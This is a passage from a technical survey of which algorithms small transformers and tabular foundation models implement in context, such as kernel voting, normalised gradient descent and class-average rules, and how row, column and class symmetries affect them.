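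| Ahn and colleagues | Two, restricted | Both isotropic | Two steps with a step size per coordinate are optimal |
| Ahn and colleagues | Any number, restricted | Covariances $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma^{-1}$ | Preconditioned descent is a critical point, at least in the limit |
| Zhang and colleagues | One | Inputs with any covariance, isotropic weights | Training converges to one preconditioned step |

Von Oswald and colleagues' projection matrix also contains the factor $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, so a layer with fixed weights takes the right step for only one prompt length. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that nothing explains how a transformer would obtain this factor, and that it becomes infinite when there are no examples. Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues avoid this by building the division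 by $n$ into the layer. Mahankali and colleagues leave out the division, but their best step size depends on $n$, which they hold fixed.

A less visible assumption is that the hidden weights average zero, which makes zero the natural starting point for gradient descent. In *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024), the tasks share a nonzero average weight vector. Linear attention alone then leaves an error it cannot remove, because the query token starts with a zero where the construction needs the initial prediction. Adding a linear version of the multilayer perceptron reduces this error.

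Softmax attention needs a separate analysis, and *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that for classification it corresponds to gradient descent with a kernel. Shen and colleagues raise a more basic objection to extending any of these results to language models. The theorems concern transformers trained specifically on prompts of labelled examples, while language models acquire in-context learning from ordinary text. And if reordering the examples changes a language model's answer, the model cannot be running gradient descent on their average loss.

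## Which algorithms do small trained transformers run?

Order sensitivity rules out gradient descent on the average loss, but order invariance does not establish it, because many other algorithms also ignore the order of the examples. Take three points on a line, with the label minus at 1 and the label plus at 4 and 5, and the query input 1.5. Four rules that treat these examples as a set split two against two:

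| Rule | Calculation | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step for a linear classifier | $(-1 + 4 + 5) \cdot 1.5 = 12$ | plus |
| Nearest neighbour | 1 is closest | minus |
| Majority of the three nearest | one minus, two plus | plus |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 0.88 for minus, 0.05 for plus | minus |

Permutation invariance therefore doesn't show which rule a model follows. To find out, researchers compare the model's predictions with those of candidate algorithms, measure how it responds to small changes in the input, or inspect its weights.

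### Kernel gradient descent in a softmax classifier

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) trained a single softmax attention layer to classify points on a sphere. Each prompt has its own random class vectors, and a point belongs to the class whose vector is closest. The main setting has five dimensions, five classes and 20 examples from each class. The label $y_i$ is a list of five numbers, with a one in the correct class's position and zeros elsewhere. The layer outputs five scores for the query input, and a final softmax turns them into probabilities.

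A linear classifier that starts from zero weights gives every class the same probability. One gradient step on the cross-entropy (the average negative log probability of the right class) changes its scores for the query input to

$$\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_q),$$

apart from a constant that is the same for every class and so has no effect on the probabilities. This is linear attention again. If a Gaussian kernel $K$ replaces the dot product, the formula describes a gradient step for a linear classifier on the kernel's features. Softmax attention, for inputs of length one, also divides by the sum of the kernel values:

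$$c\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,K(x_i, x_q)}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_q)}.$$

Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a learning rate that adapts to the context. Suppose two examples of class A have kernel values 0.9 and 0.8, and one example of class B has 0.1. The classes' totals differ by 1.6. If the query input were farther from all three examples and their values were ten times smaller, the difference would be 0.16, and a fixed learning rate would leave the classifier much less confident. After the division, the difference is 0.89 in both cases.

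This learning rate is unusual, because ordinary gradient descent makes one update and uses it for every query. The formula is also kernel smoothing of the labels, multiplied by $c$. As with a linear layer's single gradient step from zero, no experiment could distinguish the two descriptions.

The evidence that trained layers do this calculation is fairly good. On 512 test prompts, the layer and the formula gave almost the same loss, probability for the right class and overall uncertainty. They also responded similarly to small changes in the query input. Dragutinović and colleagues then read the formula's two free parameters from the weights of a layer trained in three dimensions, and found 7.15 for the constant $c$ and 31.07 for the parameter that sets the kernel's width. The formula with these values reproduced the layer's behaviour, while values of 5 and 25 gave a visibly worse match.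 This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because the values came from the weights and were not fitted to the layer's predictions.

They also tested what each part of the formula contributes. A kernel step with the best width and a fixed learning rate was about as accurate as the trained layer, but had a higher loss because its confidence did not adapt. Adapting the learning rate helped little when the width was fixed at a poor value.

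In some training runs, the layer instead learned to attend most to the examples furthest from the query input and subtract their labels, which rules out classes rather than selecting one. This algorithm was more common when there were few classes. Runs that differed only in their random seed could learn different algorithms.

The algorithm a transformer runs can also depend on how long it has trained. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added a multilayer perceptron and used only 16 sets of class vectors in training. At first the model could classify points for new class vectors, and its weights resembled the kernel construction. With further training it lost much of this ability as it memorised the 16 sets, and the resemblance disappeared.

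### A student that normalises its teacher's steps

Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, find another use for the softmax denominator. Their labels are $+1$ or $-1$, and the loss of a linear classifier $\theta$ is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i e^{-y_i \theta^\top x_i}.$$

Dividing the negative gradient by the loss gives

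$$-\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{L(\theta)} = \sum_i a_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad a_i = \frac{e^{-y_i\theta^\top x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-y_j\theta^\top x_j}}.$$

The $a_i$ are softmax attention weights, with scores $-y_i\theta^\top x_i$ and values $y_i x_i$. The examples that $\theta$ classifies worst get the most weight. The softmax denominator is $n$ times the loss, so one attention layer can compute one step of normalised gradient descent exactly. Here "normalised" means that the gradient is divided by the loss, though the term usually means dividing by the gradient's length.

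The division matters as the loss gets small. Take one-dimensional examples with $y_i x_i$ equal to 1 and 3. The negative gradient is 0.259 at $\theta = 1$ and 0.0034 at $\theta = 5$, about 77 times smaller. The normalised values are 1.24 and 1.00. Plain gradient descent becomes very slow once it has classified all the examples correctly, although its direction can still improve. Both methods eventually approach the direction with the widest margin between the classes. After $L$ steps, the distance from that direction shrinks roughly as $1/L$ for the normalised method and $\log\log L/\log L$ for plain descent.

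Zhang and Cao also prove that training can produce such a layer. They trained a layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, starting from a random unit vector $\theta_0$. With Gaussian inputs of variance $\sigma^2$ and enough examples per prompt, the layer's weights converge to a normalised step of size about $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$. Zhang and Cao conclude that transformers may learn algorithms different from the one they are trained to imitate.

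A softmax layer of this form cannot copy the teacher exactly, because its weights always sum to one and so it has to divide by the loss. But the loss hardly varies during training. In high dimensions, $\theta_0$ is almost perpendicular to the true classifier, so $y_i\theta_0^\top x_i$ is approximately Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average of its exponential is about $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. The student's larger step size cancels the division by this typical loss, so its update nearly matches the teacher's. The two algorithms differ mainly when the layer runs repeatedly and the loss falls.

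Zhang and Cao ran the trained layer repeatedly on prompts with Gaussian, Laplace and uniform inputs, stretched by random matrices. Its successive outputs stayed very close to those of normalised gradient descent and were better than those of plain gradient descent. A 20-layer model with shared weights, trained from scratch to output the true classifier, learned the same weight pattern, though the theorem about training covers only one layer.

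The input format helps the model a good deal by providing a place to store a classifier. The query token has a slot for the current $\theta$, which the model returns instead of a label. Each example's token also already contains the product $y_i x_i$.

### Methods that use curvature

Normalisation changes the length of a gradient step. Second-order methods also correct its direction for the curvature of the loss. For least squares we again need $A$, the average of $x_i x_i^\top$, and $b$, the average of $y_i x_i$. Newton's iteration improves an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $A$ by

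$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k A M_k,$$

and the estimated weights are $M_k b$. If $A$ has the value $\lambda$ along some direction and $M_k$ has the value $m$, the share of the error that remains is $1 - \lambda m$. The next iteration leaves $(1 - \lambda m)^2$.

In the earlier example with $\lambda$ equal to 1 and 4, a gradient step of the best size leaves 60% of the error in each direction. Starting from there, four iterations of Newton's method reduce the error to 36%, 13%, 1.7% and then 0.03%. Gradient descent needs 16 steps in total to reach 0.03%. Both methods depend on the examples only through $A$ and $b$, so they are permutation invariant.

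Fu and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers trained on linear regression make second-order updates. The proposal is less distant from gradient descent than it sounds. GD++, the algorithm that von Oswald and colleagues found in trained stacks of linear attention, changes $\lambda$ to $\lambda(1-\gamma\lambda)^2$ in each layer. Suppose every $\lambda$ is close to 1, so that $\lambda = 1 + \varepsilon$, and set $\gamma = 1/3$. The new value is

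$$\frac{4}{9}\Big(1 - \tfrac{3}{4}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\varepsilon^3\Big).$$

A deviation of 10% therefore shrinks to less than 0.8% in one layer, and with $\gamma$ adjusted for the new scale, the next layer reduces it to less than 0.01%. All directions are then so nearly alike that a single gradient step removes almost all the remaining error. So with the right settings, GD++ can also converge at a second-order rate, which is easy to miss when it is called gradient descent.

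These methods are easier to tell apart by their errors after successive layers than by their final error, which is similar for all of them if the network is deep enough for each to converge. At each step, plain gradient descent reduces the error in each direction by a constant factor, while Newton's iteration squares it.

### Using symmetry to read the weights

GD++ gains speed by changing the inputs rather than by moving a classifier faster. *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz and three others, 2025) also explains a trained linear transformer by how its representations of the data change. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) gives the same kind of explanation for softmax attention on a classification task.

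The task has seven input features and three classes. Each class has a random direction, and a point belongs to the class whose direction has the largest dot product with it. The inputs are Gaussian, so there is no gap between the classes. With 64 examples per prompt, transformers of one, two and five layers were competitive with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and deeper models did better.

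The trained weights have little visible structure. Each token has ten entries, seven for the input and three for the label. Two 10-by-10 matrices describe each layer, one for the attention scores and one for the update. A network can carry out the same algorithm in many internal coordinate systems, and nothing in training favors one that people can read.

Lutz and colleagues remove much of this freedom with two symmetries of the task. Reordering the seven features in every input, including the query input, should not change the prediction. Renaming the classes should change only the name of the predicted class. (Symmetry over the examples needs no enforcement, because the model has no position codes.) During training, each layer computes

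$$Z_{\ell+1} = Z_\ell + \mathrm{Attn}(Z_\ell P_\ell)\,P_\ell^\top,$$

where the rows of $Z_\ell$ are the tokens and $P_\ell$ shuffles the features among themselves and the label entries among themselves. The weights could simply absorb a fixed shuffle, so Lutz and colleagues draw a new one for every prompt and layer. They remove the shuffles after training.

If a weight matrix acts in the same way under every shuffle, its seven diagonal entries for features must be equal, and its off-diagonal entries for features must equal one another. The same goes for the labels, and each of the two blocks that mix features with labels must contain a single repeated number. The matrix therefore has six free numbers instead of 100.

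Training then sets three of the six numbers in each matrix close to zero, those for the two mixing blocks and for the off-diagonal feature entries. The off-diagonal label entries take almost exactly the value needed to subtract each label's average over the classes from that label. This leaves two numbers per matrix, one for features and one for labels.

### Does the constrained model still do the same thing?

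Since the constraint produces much of the tidiness, tidy weights are no evidence about ordinary transformers unless the two kinds of model behave alike. Lutz and colleagues made three comparisons on identical prompts:

- They measured how the class scores respond to small changes in the query input. The rank correlation between the two kinds of model was above 0.95.
- They measured how strongly each example influences the scores. Here the correlation was about 0.8.
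- They compared the probabilities for the right class on 10,000 tasks, after averaging over five training runs. The agreement was $R^2 > 0.98$, where 1 would be perfect.

The correlation of 0.8 was at least as high as that between two ordinary models trained from different random weights. When the prompts differed, the correlations were close to zero.

Reducing each matrix to two numbers shrinks a five-layer model from 1,000 numbers to 20, but loses some accuracy. The constrained model's outputs matched the ordinary transformer's with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. For the simplified version, the $R^2$ fell to about 0.9, leaving about a tenth of the variation unexplained.

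These comparisons cover only the function from prompts to predictions, so even close agreement cannot establish which intermediate steps the ordinary transformer uses. Lutz and colleagues themselves stress that many internal computations can give the same function.

### A recursion that moves the examples

Let $x_j$ and $y_j$ be the current input and label in token $j$, and let $\bar y_j$ be the label after subtracting its average over the classes. Each layer computes the weights

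$$a_{ji} = \frac{e^{\alpha x_j^\top x_i + \gamma \bar y_j^\top \bar y_i}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha x_j^\top x_k + \gamma \bar y_j^\top \bar y_k}}$$

and then updates every token, including the query token:

$$x_j \leftarrow x_j + \alpha' \sum_i a_{ji}\,x_i, \qquad y_j \leftarrow y_j + \gamma' \sum_i a_{ji}\,\bar y_i.$$

The sums run over the examples only. The four numbers $\alpha$, $\gamma$, $\alpha'$ and $\gamma'$ can differ from layer to layer. A token attends to examples with similar inputs and labels, and its own input and label move towards theirs. Each update is a weighted average of the examples, so their order makes no difference.

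A small example has two inputs of class A, at 2 and 1, one input of class B, at −1, and a query input at 0.5. The labels are $(1, 0)$ for A and $(0, 1)$ for B, which become $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ after we subtract the average of the two label vectors. The query starts with the label $(0, 0)$. We use $\alpha = 1$, $\gamma = 5$, $\alpha' = 0.08$ and $\gamma' = 0.1$, the values from one of Lutz and colleagues' simulations.

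For the query, the label term is zero and the scores are just 1, 0.5 and −0.5. The weights are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, and the weighted average of the inputs is 1.30. The query input moves to $0.5 + 0.08 \cdot 1.30 = 0.60$, and its label becomes $(0.038, -0.038)$, a slight lean towards A. The examples also have labels to compare, which adds 2.5 to a score within a class and subtracts 2.5 between classes:

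| Token | Input before | Weight on class A | Input after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of A | 2 | 100% | 2.15 |
| Example of A | 1 | 100% | 1.14 |
| Example of B | −1 | 0.1% | −1.08 |
| Query | 0.5 | 88% | 0.60 |

Without the label term, the example of class B would have put 16% of its weight on class A. The tokens move partly because each one grows when it adds an average to itself. But the distance between the class means grows by 9%, while the distance between the two examples of A grows by only 1%. In the next layer, the query puts 94% of its weight on class A, because it has moved closer to that class and now has a label that matches it.

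Gradient descent for a classifier keeps the inputs fixed and weights each example by its error, so an example that the classifier already fits has little influence. The recursion changes the inputs and never computes an error. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, labels turn into residuals and shrink as the fit improves, whereas in the recursion the examples' labels grow, by almost exactly 10% in our case. GD++ also changes the inputs, but without using the labels. Lutz and colleagues compare the recursion to mean shift, a clustering method that repeatedly moves each point towards the average of its neighbours.

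### When does the recursion classify correctly?

Lutz and colleagues analyse the case in which label agreement dominates the attention among the examples, so that each example attends only to its own class. They prove that the class means then move steadily apart along the directions that separate the classes, even when there is no gap between the classes.

The theorem about the query does need one. Every example of the right class must have a larger dot product with the query input than every other example has. The examples of that class must also be more similar to one another than any of them is to an example outside it. If the smallest differences are $\Delta$ and $\Gamma$, the inputs have length at most one, and there are $K$ classes of equal size, the condition on $\alpha$ is

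$$\alpha\Delta \ge \log K + \log\Big(1 + \frac{2}{\min(\Delta,\Gamma)}\Big).$$

With three classes and both differences equal to 0.5, $\alpha$ must be at least 5.4. The query's margin then grows by a factor of at least $1+\alpha'$ per layer, and after some delay the margin in its label grows exponentially too.

The training task rarely meets these conditions. Among 64 Gaussian points in seven dimensions, some pairs from the same class will almost certainly be less similar than some pairs from different classes. The theorem is also about suitably chosen parameter values, not the ones the transformer learned. It explains how such a recursion can classify, but not why the trained model does well on prompts without a gap.

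### The same pattern on other tasks

Lutz and colleagues retrained the models on three variations of the task and found the same pattern of weights each time. One variation gave 30% of the examples a random wrong label, and another assigned each point to the nearest of several random centres. The constraint allows so few patterns that finding the same one each time is weaker evidence than it first appears, but the constrained and ordinary models again agreed closely.

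The third variation distinguishes the recursion more sharply from descent on the labelled examples. Lutz and colleagues gave each prompt eight labelled examples and up to 120 unlabelled points, and shifted the inputs slightly towards their class directions. As the number of unlabelled points grew, the transformer's accuracy rose from about 75% to over 80%. Logistic regression and the support vector machine did not improve, because they minimise a loss on the labelled examples alone. When random noise replaced the unlabelled points, the transformer lost its advantage over the support vector machine. These results fit an algorithm that moves points towards their neighbours, which can benefit from unlabelled data.

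Lutz and colleagues ran the recursion directly on two-dimensional data. It could separate concentric rings of points, but they found no parameter values that reliably separated two intertwined spirals, whose class means nearly coincide.

The models in all these experiments have one attention head per layer and no multilayer perceptrons or layer normalisation. The method also depends on the task having the right symmetries. If one input varies much more than another, the best linear attention layer uses a different step size for each. Forcing the layer to treat the two alike would make its weights tidier, but it would then run a worse algorithm.

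### Nearest neighbours, one at a time

A single attention layer cannot run every algorithm that ignores the order of the examples. In *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction*, Wu and Cao (2026) study prediction by majority vote among the $K$ examples nearest to the query input. One layer is enough for $K = 1$, because attention with a large scale puts nearly all its weight on the closest example. They prove that for odd $K$ from 3 up to two less than the number of examples, one attention layer cannot give the right answer on every prompt, whatever its parameters.

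The proof is easiest to follow for $K = 3$. In a single layer, the strength of an example's vote can depend on its distance from the query input, but not on how many other examples are closer. Suppose two examples, $f$ and $g$, are slightly further from the query than a third, $e$. If these are the three nearest examples and $f$ and $g$ disagree with $e$, the majority is against $e$, so the votes of $f$ and $g$ must together outweigh its vote.

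If two other examples with opposite labels now move closer than $e$, then $e$ becomes the third nearest and its vote decides the outcome. Since $f$ and $g$ should no longer count, $e$ must outweigh both of them. But the distances of $e$, $f$ and $g» have not changed, so neither have their votes, and the two requirements contradict each other.

Wu and Cao show that the same layer succeeds if it can write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each step adds a token that records the total of the votes so far and marks the examples already used, identifying them by their position codes. With unit-length input vectors, an unused example scores $\alpha x_i^\top x_q$, and a used example scores about $2\alpha$ less than it otherwise would. Dot products between such vectors differ by at most 2, so no used example can have the highest score again.

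Suppose the three nearest examples have dot products 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 with the query input, and votes −1, +1 and +1. The layer first selects the example with dot product 0.9, and the total is −1. That example's score, divided by $\alpha$, then falls to −1.1, so the layer selects the 0.7 example and then the 0.4 example, and the total goes to 0 and then +1. The answer is plus, although the nearest neighbour alone would give minus. The model processes examples in sequence and has position codes, but in the limit of very sharp attention its answer does not depend on the order of the examples in the prompt.

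The training theorem assumes supervision on only the first of these steps. Starting from zero weights, gradient descent makes $\alpha$ grow without bound and brings the penalty to exactly $2\alpha$ in the limit, and the model can then repeat the step for larger $K$. Wu and Cao fix the value matrix to the right form in this proof, but report that joint training from random weights also recovers the construction. In experiments with 20 examples in ten dimensions, accuracy approached 100% for $K$ = 1, 3 and 5. Models trained to answer directly were much less accurate for $K$ = 3 and 5.

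### How to tell these algorithms apart

The best way to test which algorithm a given model runs is to use prompts on which the candidate algorithms disagree. In the example at the start of this section, suppose we move the plus point from 5 to 50. One gradient step for a linear classifier then gives the query a score of 79.5 instead of 12, because it multiplies each example's vote by the size of its input. The kernel and nearest-neighbour rules give practically the same answers as before. As an example moves away, a model that smooths with a kernel changes its answer gradually, while one that selects $K$ neighbours changes its answer only when the set of neighbours changes.

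Another test is to add unlabelled points to the prompt, but it is fair only for models trained on prompts that include such points. Unlabelled points don't affect gradient descent on the labelled loss. In a single softmax layer that pools only labels, they take some of the attention and reduce every class score by the same factor, so the predicted class stays the same. In the coupled recursion, they can move the query into a different class.

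To determine which intermediate steps a deep model takes, researchers have to examine the examples' tokens after each layer, because prompts alone are not enough. If the model runs gradient descent in von Oswald and colleagues' form, these tokens should contain residuals that shrink across layers. If it runs the coupled recursion, they should contain labels that grow and inputs that cluster by class. Researchers who find one of these patterns can then change the stored values and check whether the prediction changes by the amount the algorithm implies.

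## How do models built for tables use the symmetry?

Tables are the clearest practical case of pooling. Suppose a hospital's table has one row per patient, a column for each measurement and a last column for the diagnosis. Reordering the rows doesn't change any patient's diagnosis. Rows with a diagnosis are the examples, and each row without one is a query input, or query row. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained to predict missing labels, such as these diagnoses, from the labelled rows in one pass.

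Language models pick up in-context learning from ordinary text, but these models train on nothing else. They are prior-data fitted networks of the kind Müller and colleagues introduced, and most learn from synthetic tables. A common generator draws a random graph of causes and effects, passes random numbers through it, and uses some of the resulting quantities as columns and another as the label. Zhang, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Mitra*, add tables generated from decision trees, because a model trained on causal graphs alone predicted some of these less well. Given the graph, the rows are independent draws, so the Bayes predictor for such tables ignores their order. (A real table can be different, for example if its rows record successive days and the pattern drifts.)

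### From cells to predictions

The first of these models, TabPFN, turned each row into one token. TabPFNv2, from 2025, gives each cell its own token and alternates two kinds of attention. In attention across rows, a cell attends to the same column in other rows. In attention across columns, it attends to the other cells in its own row. In *TABSWIFT*, Liu and Ye (2026) compare how much computation the two designs need. With $n$ rows and $d$ columns, a layer that has one token per row computes about $n^2$ scores, while an alternating layer computes about $dn^2 + nd^2$. For 1,000 rows and 20 columns, the first computes about 1 million scores and the second about 20.4 million.

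TabICLv2 (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by compressing each row first. One network processes each column across the rows, a second combines the columns of each row into a single vector, and a 12-layer transformer then does the in-context learning on these vectors. Mitra works on cells, like TabPFNv2, but gives each row an extra token for its label. It has no position codes for rows or columns.

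These models replace the causal mask with one that separates examples from query rows. Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026), in *TabFM*, write it as a number added to the attention score between token $i$ and token $k$:

$$M_{ik} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if row } k \text{ is an example,} \\ -\infty & \text{if row } k \text{ is a query row.} \end{cases}$$

The softmax turns a score of $-\infty$ into a weight of zero, so no token attends to a query row. The prediction for one patient therefore does not depend on which other undiagnosed patients are in the table. Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needed the same exclusion to keep the query input out of the gradient. Query rows still attend to the examples, and every example can attend to every other example, which a causal mask would prevent. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) describes an equivalent mask for TabPFN.

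Large tables cause a different problem for softmax pooling. Suppose one example matches the query row and its score is 5 higher than all the others. It gets 60% of the weight among 100 examples but only 1.5% among 10,000, because every row adds to the denominator. Multiplying the scores by a learned constant times $\log n$ counteracts this. If scaling makes the matching example's lead $2\log n$, its weight is $n^2/(n^2 + n - 1)$, which approaches 1 as the table grows. TabICLv2 uses a more flexible version, in which the scaling also depends on the query vector. In a test with one relevant example among up to 15,000 irrelevant ones, Qu and colleagues found that it kept 100% accuracy, while the model without scaling failed. The scaling preserves the symmetry because it depends on the number of examples, not their order.

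### The leading models of 2026

*Closing the Context Gap* (Zeldes, 2026) names TabPFN-3 and TabFM as the two leading tabular foundation models. Both have returned to representing each row as one token, and both use 24 layers for in-context learning. TabFM, from Google Research, has about 400 million weights. It uses position codes only along the columns, which leaves the rows unordered.

Kong and colleagues compared TabFM with other models on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that rates methods by their wins and losses against one another. A standard random forest has a rating of 1000. On classification, TabFM scored 1769 without tuning, compared with 1768 for EXAONE-Tabular, 1642 for TabPFN-3 and 1586 for TabICLv2. Its lead was larger on regression, where it scored 2055 and TabPFN-3 scored 1867.

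TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows. Its final classification step, which *TabPFN-3* (2026) sets out, is softmax pooling in its plainest form:

$$p = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i a_i^{(h)} y_i,$$

where $H$ is the number of attention heads, $a_i^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to example $i$, and $y_i$ is that example's label, written as a list with a one for its class and zeros elsewhere. The prediction is a weighted vote among the examples. In this model the designers put the vote there deliberately, but some earlier models seem to have learned one.

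### A vote or a class average

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether TabPFNv2, TabICLv2 and Mitra, which have similar accuracy, reach it in the same way. The study used 49 classification datasets, most from the public repository OpenML, on which the models' average accuracies were 0.854, 0.864 and 0.860.

Biloš and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer. In TabPFNv2, the classifier's accuracy rose from 0.47 at layer 8 to 0.78 at layer 9 (the 12 layers are numbered from 0). Attention across rows is also sharpest at layer 9, where the largest weight averages 0.925. When they added up these attention weights for each class and predicted the class with the highest total, they got an accuracy of 0.804. The probabilities from this weighted vote had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's own.

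This is kernel smoothing of the labels with a learned measure of similarity. Distances between the raw inputs explained on average 22% of the variation in the attention weights, and distances between the activations one layer earlier explained 48%.

To test whether the model needs these weights, Biloš and colleagues replaced them with uniform attention at layer 9. Accuracy on a panel of ten datasets fell from 0.874 to 0.488, which is about the score for always guessing the most common class on the full benchmark. Disabling the perceptron in any one layer lowered accuracy by a similar amount, so the model needs both the vote and the perceptrons. In the regression version of TabPFNv2, uniform attention reduced the share of variance explained only from 0.789 to 0.585. Attention in that version is already much more spread out, with a largest weight of about 0.26.

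TabICLv2, by contrast, lost at most 2.3 points of accuracy when its first or last in-context layer used uniform attention, and at most 3.9 when any two neighbouring layers did. Accuracy collapsed only when all 12 layers used uniform attention, falling from 0.862 to 0.572. TabICLv2's predictions resemble those of a class-average rule, which averages the final vectors of the examples in each class and assigns the query row to the class with the nearest average. This rule reached an accuracy of 0.854.

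A small example shows why the two rules need different representations. Suppose class A has examples at 0 and 10 on a line, class B has examples at 4 and 5, and the query is at 1. A vote with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 gives A about 98% of the weight, because its example at 0 is close to the query. The class-average rule picks B, because B's average of 4.5 is closer to the query than A's average of 5. That rule would work only if earlier layers had already moved the two examples of A together.

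Biloš and colleagues tested this dependence by applying each rule to all three models:

| Model | Own prediction | Attention vote | Class average | Five nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 0.854 | 0.804 | 0.523 | 0.547 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.864 | 0.470 | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| Mitra | 0.860 | 0.815 | 0.769 | 0.789 |

The swaps between TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 lower the score by 33 and 39 points. For Mitra, the vote at layer 9 comes closest, but the other rules are nearly as close. The nearest-neighbour rule works as well as class averages on TabICLv2, which also weakens the case for class averages in particular. The experiment does show that the model's final vectors cluster by class.

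The votes match their models less closely. Biloš and colleagues set a limit of 3 points for the accuracy gap between a rule and its model, but the average gap for the vote is 5.0 points on TabPFNv2 and 4.5 on Mitra. On TabPFNv2, 40 of the 49 datasets still individually meet the limits on accuracy and correlation. The match is worst when there are many classes. Biloš and colleagues present the rules as descriptions of how predictions depend on inputs, not as claims about internal computation.

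Biloš and colleagues also tried to predict how each model would fail. Flipping the labels of the most central 15% of examples should mislead a vote, and TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points, TabICLv2 3.3 and Mitra 2.8. Replacing every value with its rank in its column distorts distances, and TabPFNv2 lost 8.0 points and TabICLv2 10.1. Mitra, which converts values to quantiles anyway, lost only 0.4. A small neural network trained afresh on the altered data lost 2.8 and 4.3 points in the two tests, which they take as evidence for their rules. But gradient-boosted trees, which use neither rule, lost 4.8 and 7.6 points, so the tests don't distinguish models that vote or average from other models.

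### Columns and class names

A table has two symmetries besides the order of its rows. Moving the weight column in front of the height column should not change a diagnosis. Changing the hospital's codes for its three diagnoses from 0, 1 and 2 to 2, 0 and 1 should not change it either, as long as the prediction uses the new code.

All three models are invariant to the order of the rows by construction. Only Mitra is invariant to the order of the columns too, because it embeds every column in the same way and has no position codes. TabPFN's column codes make it sensitive to column order, although *MultiModalPFN* describes its alternating attention as invariant over both rows and columns. None of the models is invariant to how the classes are numbered, because each has a learned vector for each class number and a fixed output position for each class.

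In practice, reordering the columns or renaming the classes rarely changes the trained models' predictions. Randomly reordering the columns left 98.2% of TabPFNv2's and TabICLv2's predicted labels unchanged. Renaming the classes left 96.7% and 97.7% of their predictions unchanged, respectively, and about 96% of Mitra's. But column order can affect accuracy more on a difficult dataset. On a dataset about defects in printing cylinders, TabPFNv2's accuracy varied by 8 points between column orders, compared with a median of 2.7 points across datasets.

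Biloš and colleagues traced the dependence on column order to particular parameters and removed them without retraining:

| Model | Parameters removed | Reorderings that then have no effect | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Matrix that gives each column group its own code | Moving whole pairs of columns | 0.854, 0.854 |
| TabICLv2 | Rotary position codes along the columns | Shifting all columns in a circle | 0.864, 0.862 |
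| TabICLv1 | Rotary position codes along the columns | Any reordering | 0.851, 0.697 |

Their analysis shows that the first two edits give narrower symmetries, although they describe both as giving exact column invariance. TabPFNv2 still processes columns in pairs, so separating a pair can change the prediction. Even when whole pairs were moved, only six of nine synthetic checks passed. TabICLv2 combines each column with the columns one and three places further on, wrapping around at the end. In general, only circular shifts preserve these groups. Of the models that needed editing, only the older TabICLv1 became invariant to every reordering, and it lost 15 points.

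The effect of class names is simpler to remove. With three classes, one can run the model three times, each time testing one class against the other two, and choose the class with the highest probability. Renaming the classes then only changes the order of the runs. This made the predictions consistent on every dataset and left Mitra's accuracy on 24 datasets with several classes at 0.841. The drawback is that it requires one run per class.

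A common alternative is to average predictions over several column orders, which makes a model approximately invariant to column order but requires more computation. Wakayama and Suzuki analysed the same kind of averaging for examples. TabPFN-3 still averages over permuted versions of the dataset. Its voting step treats all classes alike, but earlier layers add a learned vector for each class number, so the whole model need not be invariant to class names.

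### Training with the symmetry built in

Removing a parameter from a trained model shows how much the model's weights rely on it, but a model trained without that parameter might learn not to need it. To test this, Biloš and colleagues trained four versions of TabICLv1 from scratch, each for 100,000 steps on the same kind of synthetic data. Two versions had no rotary codes along the columns, and two had a class-invariant design. That design gives each class its own column of zeros and ones for the labels and computes every class's score with the same network.

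| Column position codes | Class-invariant design | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.829 |
| No | No | 0.821 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.826 |
| No | Yes | 0.803 |

Training without column codes lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, far less than the 15 points lost by removing them after training, so most of the larger loss came from weights that had adapted to the codes. The class-invariant design lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, but the two changes together lowered it by 2.6, more than the sum of their separate losses. Each version was trained only once, so the smallest differences could be chance. The results give no evidence that building in these symmetries improves accuracy, at least in this architecture.

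### When symmetry erases the answer

Column invariance can do harm if a model applies it in the wrong place. Take a table with three columns of zeros and ones that contains each of the eight possible rows once, and let the label be the value in the first column. Suppose that a model summarises each row in a way that ignores the order of its cells. The summary can then record only how many ones the row contains:

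| Ones in the row | Rows | Labels | Best answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 1 |
| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 of 3 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |

The model has to give all rows with the same summary the same answer, so it can get at most six of the eight right, an accuracy of 0.75. More examples or a better final layer can't help, because the summary has lost the position of the ones, a problem called representation collapse. The collapse does no harm if the label is the majority value in the row, because that depends only on the number of ones.

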